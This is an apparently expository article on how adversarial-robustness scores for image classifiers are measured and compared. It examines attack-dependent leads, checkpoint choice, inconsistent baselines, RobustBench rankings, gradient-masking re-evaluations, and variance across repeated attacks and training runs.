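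| $l^p$-FGSM | PGD-50 with 10 restarts, AutoAttack; bounds from 2/255 to 16/255 | 3 for AutoAttack | Over the 3 seeds, on CIFAR-10 | Unstated | Retrained on CIFAR, copied on ImageNet |
| C²R | FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack and two more; mostly 2/255 | 5 | None | Unstated | Methods with official code |

Two of the five papers give a number of runs, and only one prints deviations.

### Leads that depend on the attack

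On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, DDG's strongest rival among the single-step methods is TDAT. Using the checkpoints with the best PGD-10 scores, Zhao and colleagues report these figures:

| Column | DDG | TDAT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.96 | 40.29 | +0.67 |
| PGD-10 | 34.42 | 33.56 | +0.86 |
| PGD-20 | 33.92 | 33.17 | +0.75 |
| PGD-50 | 33.79 | 33.06 | +0.73 |
| APGD | 33.86 | 33.15 | +0.71 |
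| C&W | 28.42 | 28.47 | −0.05 |
| AutoAttack | 26.54 | 26.61 | −0.07 |

DDG is 86 images ahead under PGD-10 and seven images behind under AutoAttack. Its leads under the first five attacks are nearly the same size, probably because all five increase the cross-entropy. (The paper does not name APGD's loss, but the APGD scores are very close to those for PGD-50.) The lead disappears under C&W, which uses the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, DDG's lead over TDAT shrinks even more, from 4.08 points under PGD-10 to 0.02 under AutoAttack.

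Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the aims of the attacks. They say PGD pushes an image away from its correct class towards any other class, while C&W searches for the easiest wrong class to reach. Sharper boundaries between classes would then hinder PGD but could help C&W. This may explain the pattern, but the PGD lead still isn't evidence of greater robustness, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. LAS-AWP, a slower method that trains with ten attack steps, also beats DDG under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, with 27.23% accuracy.

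A3's lead also shrinks under AutoAttack. With ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it leads FPCM, the best rival module, by 3.85 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.11 under AutoAttack. PIAT's lead over CFA, the best rival in its table, instead grows from 0.81 points under PGD-20 to 1.83 under AutoAttack, so the result on the stronger test supports the method more.

Gonçalves and colleagues also repeat their comparison with two networks and three training methods. TRADES and MART are older variants of adversarial training whose loss uses both clean and attacked images. A WideResNet is a network with extra-wide layers, and WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, ten times the basic width. These are A3's AutoAttack leads over the best rival in each setting:

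| Training method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | +0.11 | +1.46 | +0.82 | +0.63 |
| TRADES | +0.31 | +0.22 | +1.35 | −0.92 |
| MART | +0.10 | +2.34 | +0.79 | −0.66 |

A single lead of 0.10 or 0.11 is weak evidence, but ten first places in twelve settings are much stronger evidence, even without deviations. Each setting compares A3 with seven other modules and the unmodified network, so if all nine were equally good, A3 would come first in only one or two settings on average. Part of A3's advantage may still come from tuning, because Gonçalves and colleagues tried several values for each of its hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 but ran the other modules with the values their authors recommend. They also write that A3 has the highest AutoAttack score across all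 three training methods, which is wrong for two of the Tiny-ImageNet comparisons.

### One baseline, three scores

Three of the papers train MART on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and test it at 8/255. Their scores for it are far apart:

| Paper that introduces | MART, clean | MART, PGD-20 | MART, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDG | 54.51 | 31.68 | 26.07 |
| PIAT | 55.26 | 30.10 | 24.13 |
| A3 | 57.92 | 27.41 | 22.19 |

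The AutoAttack scores span 3.88 points, or 388 images. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so most of the difference probably comes from training. Zhao and colleagues train for 110 epochs (passes through the training images) and reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, only at epochs 100 and 105. Gonçalves and colleagues train for 100 epochs and reduce it at epochs 75 and 90. Liu and colleagues start from a learning rate ten times lower than the other two groups and use seven times as much weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

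Comparing new methods across these papers would therefore be badly misleading. MART is one of the older baselines in the DDG paper, but its score there, 26.07%, is above A3's best ResNet-18 score on CIFAR-100 (24.81%) and two test images below PIAT's 26.09%. An author who copied MART's score from one of the other papers could raise or lower a new method's margin over MART by several points without changing the method.

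For ImageNet, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* copies the rival methods' scores from an earlier paper. At a bound of 4/255, $l^p$-FGSM leads the best of them by 2.07 points under PGD-50. Part of that lead may come from differences in how the two groups trained their models. A lead of that size would be convincing if one group had trained all the models under the same conditions.

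Retraining every rival under common settings removes this problem, but the chosen settings may suit some methods better than others.

### Best and final checkpoints

During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images often peaks and then declines, while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The choice of checkpoint can therefore matter more than the choice of method. Liu and colleagues report both the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 score and the last one. These are the AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100 for PIAT and four of its seven rivals:

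| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PIAT | 26.09 | 25.13 |
| CFA | 24.26 | 21.58 |
| MART | 24.13 | 22.35 |
| TRADES | 23.91 | 22.70 |
| PGD-AT | 23.85 | 19.55 |

PIAT is first in both columns. The other four methods are within half a point of one another at their best checkpoints but spread over more than three points at their final ones. CFA is 0.35 points ahead of TRADES at the best checkpoint and 1.12 behind at the final one. PGD-AT loses 4.30 points between its best and final checkpoints, so comparing a new method's best checkpoint with PGD-AT's final one could show a gain of four points even if the method adds nothing.

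When two methods have similar scores, their ranking can depend on the rule for choosing a checkpoint, even if the same rule applies to both. On CIFAR-100, DDG has an AutoAttack score of 26.54% at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 score and 26.79% at the last checkpoint. TDAT scores 26.61% at both. DDG is therefore 0.07 percentage points behind TDAT at the checkpoint chosen by PGD-10, and 0.18 points ahead at the last one.

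Liu and colleagues train on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and test on the 10,000 test images. That leaves no separate images for choosing a checkpoint, so they probably chose one by its score on the test images.

### Where a deviation accompanies the margin

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* allows a direct comparison of margins with deviations, though only on CIFAR-10. Its AutoAttack scores are means over three seeds, for a WideResNet-28-10:

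| Bound | $l^p$-FGSM | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.14 ± 0.62 | FGSM, 74.72 ± 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 4/255 | 62.12 ± 0.42 | FGSM, 61.58 ± 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 8/255 | 42.43 ± 0.58 | N-FGSM, 41.65 ± 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 12/255 | 32.13 ± 0.71 | N-FGSM, 30.17 ± 1.16 | 1.96 |
| 16/255 | 25.89 ± 0.59 | N-FGSM, 22.50 ± 0.89 | 3.39 |

At the usual bound of 8/255, the lead of 0.78 is larger than either deviation, but the two ranges overlap: 42.43 − 0.58 is 41.85, and 41.65 + 0.45 is 42.10. The caption gives the number of seeds but not the formula for the second figure. If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the lead is

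$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58^2+0.45^2}{3}} = 0.42$$

and the lead is almost twice as large. If they are already standard errors, there is no division by 3. The result is then 0.73, about the same as the lead. The comparison is much clearer at 16/255, where the lead is several times as large as the deviations.

A deviation over seeds measures only the variation that comes from changing the seed. N-FGSM scores 41.65% here, but 44.54% in the DDG paper, which uses a smaller network and the same bound. The 2.89-point difference is more than six times the printed deviation of 0.45. The deviation is useful for comparing two methods within one set-up, but it can't be used to predict how well N-FGSM will do in a different one.

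Li and colleagues trained five times for each score but report only the averages, so readers cannot see how much the runs differed. Their method, C²R, has a large lead in some comparisons. On CIFAR-100 with 50 synthetic images per class and a bound of 2/255, it beats the best rival, SRe²L, by 4.57 points under PGD (12.61% against 8.04%). The AutoAttack table omits SRe²L, and there C²R leads the better of the two remaining rivals by 0.96 points.

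Other leads are tiny. At 8/255, the table highlights a gain of 0.03 points under PGD, from 0.67% to 0.70%, which is three images per run. Both scores are below the 1% that random guessing would achieve on clean images.

Gaps of a tenth of a point are also small enough to come from mistakes in preparing a table:

- Zhao and colleagues give DDG's PGD-10 score on CIFAR-100 as 34.42% in the table and 34.32% in the text.
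- Liu and colleagues state a lead of 1.96 points under AutoAttack, but that is the lead over MART. Over CFA, the best rival in their table, it is 1.83.
- In the CIFAR-100 results of Gonçalves and colleagues for WideResNet-34-10, a module called RiFT has the same seven scores, to the last digit, with MART as with ordinary adversarial training. Two separately trained models would almost never agree so exactly, so someone probably copied the row by mistake.
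- Li and colleagues print "+0.00" where C²R is behind. In one Tiny-ImageNet comparison under AutoAttack, it scores 4.53% and its rival 10.49%.

None of these slips overturns a paper's main result. A lead of 0.1 points, however, is no larger than some of them.

### How RobustBench tests a model

In all five papers, the authors attacked their own models. Croce and colleagues, who created the public leaderboard RobustBench, run AutoAttack on models trained by other groups. Each entry is one trained model, listed with its clean accuracy, robust accuracy, network and source paper. Many of the models are free to download, so anyone can attack them again.

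The leaderboard accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model's output must have a gradient that is generally not zero. A model that first rounds the pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule, because a very small change to a pixel then has no effect on the output.
- The model must give the same output every time it processes the same image. If it adds randomness, an image may be correct on one pass and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
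- The model must not solve an optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive.

Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Testing them fairly requires an attack designed for each defence, and such attacks are hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

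They also invite other researchers to try stronger attacks. A column headed "best known" gives the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation, and the ranking follows this column. On CIFAR-100, four of the 38 entries have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. One of them, MeanSparse, has the highest AutoAttack score on the list (44.78%) but ranks second, because another attack reduced its accuracy to 42.25%, below the first-place model's best known score of 42.66%.

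Croce and colleagues set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not for Tiny-ImageNet. Evidence on Tiny-ImageNet therefore comes mainly from tables in individual papers, with a few shared comparisons such as the FastAT Benchmark.

### Reading the CIFAR-100 ranking

On 3 April 2026, the newest entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list were from 2024, so none of the five recent methods was on it. The best known scores on the list ranged from 18.95% to 42.66%. Of the 37 gaps between consecutive ranks, 26 were smaller than 0.5 percentage points, and 16 of those were no larger than 0.20 points.

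Ranks 19 to 22 are an example:

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 62.99 | 31.20 |
| 20 | WideResNet-34-10 | 1 million | 65.93 | 31.15 |
| 21 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 64.32 | 31.13 |
| 22 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.66 | 31.08 |

The models ranked 19 and 22 differ by only 12 images out of 10,000 under AutoAttack, while those ranked 19 and 20 differ by 294 images in clean accuracy. Someone choosing among the four models ranked 19 to 22 would have good reason to compare clean accuracy first.

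The leaderboard prints no deviations because each entry is one model, with no repeated runs to calculate them from. The scores are nearly exact for these four models, since rerunning AutoAttack on the same weights would give almost the same numbers. But each score reflects only one training run of its method. Cho and colleagues trained one method five times on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100 and found PGD scores up to 0.40 points apart. If these four methods vary even roughly as much, training each one again could easily reverse their order.

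The network often makes a much larger difference. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* scores 42.67% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16 and 38.83% with a WideResNet-28-10. The two models were trained by the same method but are 3.84 points apart, and three other entries rank between them. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* appears three times, with scores of 34.64%, 32.06% and 28.50%. The lowest score is for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. The method ranks 31st with that network and 10th with the largest one.

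Training data also matters. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* has two entries with the same network, one at 36.88% with extra data and one at 30.03% without. The leaderboard has a column for extra data, but it does not count images produced by a generative model. In the table above, the two models trained with a million synthetic images therefore have a cross in that column, as do the two trained without them. Only a note under the title mentions the synthetic images.

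Three entries also use the slightly smaller bound of 0.031. They are in the same ranking as the rest, again with a note.

A fairer comparison keeps the network fixed and excludes models trained with extra or synthetic data. That leaves thirteen WideResNet-34-10 entries, two of them tested at 0.031, with scores from 24.57% to 32.52%. Chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a range of almost eight points, so the list does separate strong methods from weak ones. It is much less useful for ranking the second and third entries, which scored 31.91% and 31.85%.

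Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. It does this well for ideas that raise robust accuracy by several points. For smaller gains, a reader would need to compare several models trained by each method, with the same network and data.

### Does the benchmark measure the right thing?

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, doubt that AutoAttack scores are a good guide to safety in practical applications, a criticism that would apply even to a large and repeatable lead. They argue that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, and that simple detection programs and human observers can recognise the altered images almost every time. They report that other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They also object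 that results on tiny images may not carry over to larger ones, because attacks that use gradients seem to become easier to detect as resolution increases.

The two sides judge the size of the change by different standards. Croce and colleagues choose the bound so that the correct label stays the same, but a change that meets that standard can still be plainly visible. Visibility is the more useful test for someone who wants to know whether an attack would go unnoticed, and by that test the bound of 8/255 may allow the attacker too large a change.

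The argument from detection is weaker against an attacker who knows the whole system, as RobustBench assumes. AutoAttack searches only for changes that fool the classifier. If a company put a detector in front of its classifier, an attacker who knew about both could search for changes that fool both. A high detection rate for ordinary AutoAttack images is therefore an optimistic estimate, as is robust accuracy under a weak attack.

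The objection about resolution is harder to answer for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. RobustBench has a leaderboard for ImageNet, whose images are much larger, but it uses a bound of 4/255, half the bound it uses for CIFAR-100. Those results are also for other models, so they don't show whether a method that leads by a few tenths of a percentage point on CIFAR-100 would also lead on larger photographs.

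Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. They defend studying it partly because it has uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. They also keep separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which imitate the ways images degrade naturally. Those tests have no attacker, and the score is the average accuracy over several kinds and strengths of corruption.

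## What happened when published models were attacked again

Testing whether an attack was too weak requires a better attack on the same model, because rerunning the original attack cannot show this. Several groups have retested published models this way, and some scores fell by 30 points or more.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. They retrained three and used the original weights for the rest. For 48 of the 49, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper had reported. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. The median fall was 3.92 points, and only four were smaller than one point. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, which may explain a little of the difference, but most of the published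 scores were still too high by much more than a few tenths of a point.

Some rankings changed too. These are three pairs of CIFAR-10 models from the re-evaluation, named after the first authors of their papers (or both authors, if there are two):

| Model | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 36.45 |
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.53 |
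| Wong | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.21 |
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 |
| Kumari | 53.04 | 51.80 | 49.12 |
| Engstrom | 53.29 | 51.72 | 49.25 |

APGD with cross-entropy is a stronger version of the PGD attack usually reported. Under that attack, Zhang and Xu's model leads Carmon's by 9.66 points, but under AutoAttack it is 23.08 points behind. The gaps in the other two pairs are small, more like those between closely ranked models in recent tables. Wong's model leads Mądry's by 1.15 points under APGD but trails by 0.83 under AutoAttack, and Kumari's goes from 0.08 ahead of Engstrom's to 0.13 behind. None of these four models is a broken defence, but the cross-entropy attack overstates the robustness of some slightly more than others.

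### Two checkpoints in one comparison

Two of the 49 models were for CIFAR-100. The score of the first, by Hendrycks and co-workers, fell from 33.5% to 28.42%, mostly because of the attack with the targeted DLR loss.

The second model's score fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, but this comparison seems to involve two different checkpoints. The model comes from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, who documented the late decline in robust accuracy on several datasets. They gave error rates for the best checkpoint and for the end of training, which convert to these accuracies:

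| | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 52.7 | 28.1 |
| End of training, mean of the last five epochs | 54.1 | 21.4 |
| Model that Croce and Hein attacked | 53.83 | 20.57 |

Both scores in the bottom row are close to those for the end of training. The PGD score is slightly lower, as expected, because Croce and Hein used 100 steps and five restarts, while Rice and colleagues used ten steps. If the attacked model is the final one, 6.7 of the 9.15 points come from the change of checkpoint and about 2.5 from the stronger attack.

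The PIAT paper supports this reading. Its final PGD-AT checkpoint scored a similar 19.55% under AutoAttack, 4.30 points below its best checkpoint. The model that scored 18.95% is also the lowest entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, and an earlier checkpoint from that model's training run would probably score several points higher.

### Bias and spread

A standard deviation over runs cannot reveal errors of this kind. Let $r_j$ be the true robust accuracy of the model from run $j$, and let $b_j$ be the share of images that it could be made to misclassify but on which the attack failed. The measured score is

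$$a_j = r_j + b_j, \qquad b_j \ge 0$$

and the average over $n$ runs is $\bar a = \bar r + \bar b$. With more runs, the standard error of $\bar a$ shrinks towards zero, but $\bar b$ does not. Repeating a weak evaluation therefore gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Statisticians call the constant part of the error bias, as distinct from the spread of the individual scores.

For two methods, A and B, the measured lead is

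$$\bar a_A - \bar a_B = (\bar r_A - \bar r_B) + (\bar b_A - \bar b_B)$$

If the attack overstates both methods' robustness equally, the second bracket is zero, and the measured lead is correct even though both scores are too high. If only method A masks its gradients, the second bracket may be far larger than any real difference between the methods.

Croce and Hein also attacked defences that add randomness, including ME-Net with adversarial training, for which the original paper reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 over five evaluations, so random variation between evaluations cannot explain the 26.5-point drop.

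### MeanSparse and the limits of AutoAttack

AutoAttack has its own bias, which is usually small but can be larger for an unusual network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operator to a network after adversarial training. In each channel, the operator replaces values close to the channel's average with the average itself and leaves the others unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

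The operator raised the AutoAttack score of the leading CIFAR-100 model at the time from 42.67% to 44.78%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. Amini and colleagues considered significance tests unnecessary because they had not retrained the network and AutoAttack's scores hardly vary. They were probably right that a second evaluation would have given almost the same score, but that score would have had the same bias.

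The operator's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients, and they checked the gain in two ways on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Attack | Without the operator | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 57.37 | 60.30 |
| PGD-50 | 51.56 | 53.89 |
| PGD-50 adapted to the operator | 51.56 | 53.56 |

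The gain held up in both checks but disappeared under a different adapted attack on the CIFAR-100 model. The 42.25% that put MeanSparse second on RobustBench comes from APGD with a substitute for the operator's gradient. The first-place model, at 42.66%, is the original network without the operator, so a lead of 2.11 points has become a deficit of 0.41. This leaves no evidence of a gain on CIFAR-100, but it does not prove that the operator does harm, because both figures are upper bounds from different attacks.

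The leaderboard does not mark the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse as potentially unreliable. Square Attack is probably too weak to expose masking that biases the result by only two or three points. On the CIFAR-10 network with the operator, Square Attack left accuracy at 60.30%, about ten points above the 50.37% that APGD left.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The largest recent correction on CIFAR-100 concerns "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 48% robust accuracy without adversarial training, more than any model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

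Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images. Because its output is partly random, they made ten runs for each result:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 ± 2.8 | 64.1 ± 2.4 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 ± 2.3 | 47.9 ± 2.7 |
| Adapted attacks combined | 10.9 ± 2.4 | 13.6 ± 1.4 |

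The second numbers are standard deviations, so the standard error of the 47.9 average is 2.7 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.85. A hundred runs would reduce it to about 0.27, but the average would still be some 34 points too high. The drop is large enough to leave no doubt about the result, even with a sample of only 100 images.

Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to the randomness and to the rule that combines the layers' predictions. They adapted their attacks to both using only known techniques.

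They also showed that a simple test devised by Zimmermann and co-workers would have revealed the problem. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack then fails to find one, the fault is in the attack. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also offered visual evidence of robustness: when an attacker changes a blank image until their model classifies it as a cat, the result has cat-like features. Robust models often produce such images, but models with little robustness can too, and Zhang and colleagues cite ME-Net as an earlier example.

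The first version of the re-evaluation report contained incorrect results because a bug in the attack code allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug. A score from an attack that exceeds the limit is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, and it can make a defence look worse than it is. For the corrected PGD attack, the authors saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

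### Masking that depends on the seed

Both of these defences add unusual parts to a network, but masking can also arise in ordinary adversarial training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 models with TRADES. (This is not the group that introduced C²R.) Two runs with the same settings but different seeds gave these results:

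| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| APGD, DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The second model is 4.31 points ahead under PGD-10 and 9.85 points behind under AutoAttack. Its low score under Square Attack suggests gradient masking. If the true values are close to the AutoAttack scores, $b_j$ in the notation above differs between the two seeds by about 14 points or more.

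Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. Seven of the ten runs at these settings met that criterion. None did when they doubled either the batch size or the weight of the robustness term in the loss. Masking is therefore a risk only at certain TRADES settings.

Choosing a checkpoint by its PGD-10 score makes this worse. An author who chose between the two models in the table this way would pick the second, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. An author who tunes a method by PGD-10 could also favour masked models without noticing. Reporting the mean over ten seeds would not help if most of the runs were masked.

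### Where strong attacks agree

AutoAttack appears to have very little remaining bias for most ordinary adversarially trained models. One possible weakness on CIFAR-100 is its limit of nine target classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) tested how much this limit matters.

Their attack, MALT, also tries nine classes, but not necessarily the ones with the highest logits. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's logit and the predicted class's logit by an estimate of how quickly the gap can close as the image changes. A class with a low logit can still be a good target if its logit rises quickly. For one ImageNet photograph on which AutoAttack had failed, the target that worked had the 52nd-highest logit.

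Such cases are rare. Melamed and colleagues attacked four models from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

| Training method | Network | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | WideResNet-28-10 | 39.18 | 39.18 |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83 | 38.79 |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-70-16 | 36.88 | 36.81 |

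The largest correction is 0.07 points, or seven images, and the order of the models stays the same. On five ImageNet models, where AutoAttack targets nine of the 999 wrong classes, MALT lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.06 points. The limit of nine targets is therefore unlikely to matter much on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. However, neither this study nor the 2020 re-evaluation included a Tiny-ImageNet model. MALT uses the same APGD attack and DLR loss as AutoAttack, so it tests the choice of targets and would probably miss much of the masking that AutoAttack misses.

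RobustBench attributes the lower scores of the two *Better Diffusion Models* entries to MALT, but still gives 36.88% as the best known score for the last model in the table. A model's "best known" score can equal its AutoAttack score because nobody has tried further attacks or because the leaderboard does not include the results, so a match does not show that the model withstood them.

Close agreement between attacks that work in different ways is better evidence, though not proof, that little bias remains. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the 2020 re-evaluation at 8/255, APGD with targeted DLR alone came within 0.24 points of the full AutoAttack score, and targeted FAB alone came within 0.78. But for two models by Wang and Zhang, whose reported scores fell by 29 and 40 points, even targeted DLR left accuracy 4.26 and 2.80 points above the AutoAttack score.

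The name of a method is a poorer guide to whether its reported score will hold up under another attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in ways that matter for training but not for evaluation, so an attack on one would probably work on the others. This is a sensible starting assumption, but AutoAttack lowered the scores of the two models by Wang and Zhang and the one by Zhang and Xu by at least 29 points each, although their papers present the methods as forms of adversarial training.

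If two ordinary adversarially trained models differ by 0.2 points under the full AutoAttack, and the individual attacks give consistent results, a weak attack is unlikely to explain the gap, and chance in training is a more likely cause. If one model has a new component that changes how gradients pass through the network, even a two-point lead has to be confirmed with an attack adapted to that component.

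### Recent evaluation practice

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that gradient masking is unlikely to have inflated its AutoAttack scores, partly because Square Attack needs no gradients. This argument is reasonable for a variant of adversarial training, and Square Attack did expose the masked TRADES model. However, MeanSparse and "Ensemble everything everywhere" show why Square Attack cannot rule out inflated scores for every defense.

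Authors sometimes shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which gives scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. It uses the same settings for every model it compares, so most of this bias should cancel. But if someone compared a score from the shortened version with one copied from RobustBench, a new method could appear to lead by half a point without being more robust.

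Independent checks also depend on working code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, each proposing a different kind of defence, and could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. These problems are not evidence of whether the defences work, but they mean that nobody can easily attack those models again. The same paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that proved ineffective when researchers re-examined them.

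## What changes when the attack or the training is repeated

A strong attack removes most of the bias from a score, but the score may still change when someone produces it again. Researchers can repeat the work in three ways, and any of them can supply the number after a plus-minus sign:

- They attack the same trained model again. The weights stay the same, and only the attack's random choices change.
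- They train the model again with the same seed. The random choices in training stay the same, but the hardware can still produce different weights.
- They train the model again with new seeds.

Suppose that the attack, the hardware and the seed each add independent variation to the score, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_S$. The experiments then measure different sums:

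| What is repeated | Squared standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|
| The attack, on one model | $\sigma_A^2$ |
| Training, with the same seed | $\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2$ |
| Training, with new seeds | $\sigma_S^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2$ |

A comparison of training methods needs the full sum in the bottom row, because a better method should give better models whatever the seed.

In a paper, "seeds" can refer to repeated attacks or repeated training. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, gives uncertainties over "5 independent random seeds". These seeds control the choice of test data and the starting points of the attacks. The ten models come from RobustBench and were not retrained. Another figure in the same list, 23.5 ± 1.8 points, is a mean and deviation across the ten models, so its ± 1.8 doesn't measure variation between repeated runs.

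### Repeating the attack on one model

AutoAttack involves chance in two places: the random starting points of its attacks and the random changes that Square Attack tries. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four published models:

| Dataset | Norm | Network | Robust accuracy | Deviation | Hours per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82 | 0.016 | 11.8 |
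| CIFAR-10 | l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80 | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84 | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31 | 0.010 | 1.6 |

(The l2 norm limits the overall length of the change instead of the largest change to any one value.)

On CIFAR-100, the deviation of 0.018 points is about two images out of 10,000. To see why it is so small, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after a fresh run of the attack. If chance acts separately on each image, the standard deviation of the score is

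$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Images that the attack always defeats ($p_i=0$) or never defeats ($p_i=1$) add nothing to the sum. AutoAttack makes so many attempts on each image that nearly all images belong to one of these groups. A deviation of 0.018 points would result if 13 of the 10,000 images each had a 50% chance of being defeated and the outcomes for the rest were certain.

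The CIFAR-100 model in this test is the AWP network, and the 0.018 does not measure how much its score would change if someone trained AWP again. A paper could correctly report 28.84 ± 0.02 on this basis, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.02 for evidence that the training method produces consistent scores.

Other strong attacks are about as repeatable. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, ran nine attacks, including AutoAttack, three times each on CIFAR-10 models. For seven robust models from RobustBench, the spread never exceeded 0.05. (They call these figures variances but discuss them as percentages, so they are probably standard deviations.) *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) describes an attack whose optimiser is a trained network. Four separately trained optimisers gave scores within 0.02 points of one another on each of four CIFAR-10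 models.

The results of some attacks depend much more on the random seed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports results for three attack seeds on eleven fixed models, with deviations of up to 1.2 points for a single model and 0.3 for the average. One likely reason is that the attack makes only 60 or 120 queries in these tests, compared with 5,000 for Square Attack.

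Close agreement between attack runs also does not mean that another group would get the same score. Wu, Pan and colleagues attacked models that Croce and colleagues had tested too. These are the AutoAttack scores for four of them on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Wu, Pan and colleagues | Spread over three attack runs | RobustBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 60.13 | 0.02 | 59.53 | 0.60 |
| HYDRA | 57.67 | 0.01 | 57.14 | 0.53 |
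| AWP, with extra data | 60.50 | 0.00 | 60.04 | 0.46 |
| MART | 56.74 | 0.01 | 56.29 | 0.45 |

On CIFAR-100, they measured 29.16% for the AWP network, 0.32 points above the mean of the four RobustBench evaluations. Both groups used published weights, the same bound and an attack of the same name, so something in their code or settings must have differed. The difference is at least twenty times the spread for every model in the table. Such discrepancies are another risk of copying a competing method's score from elsewhere.

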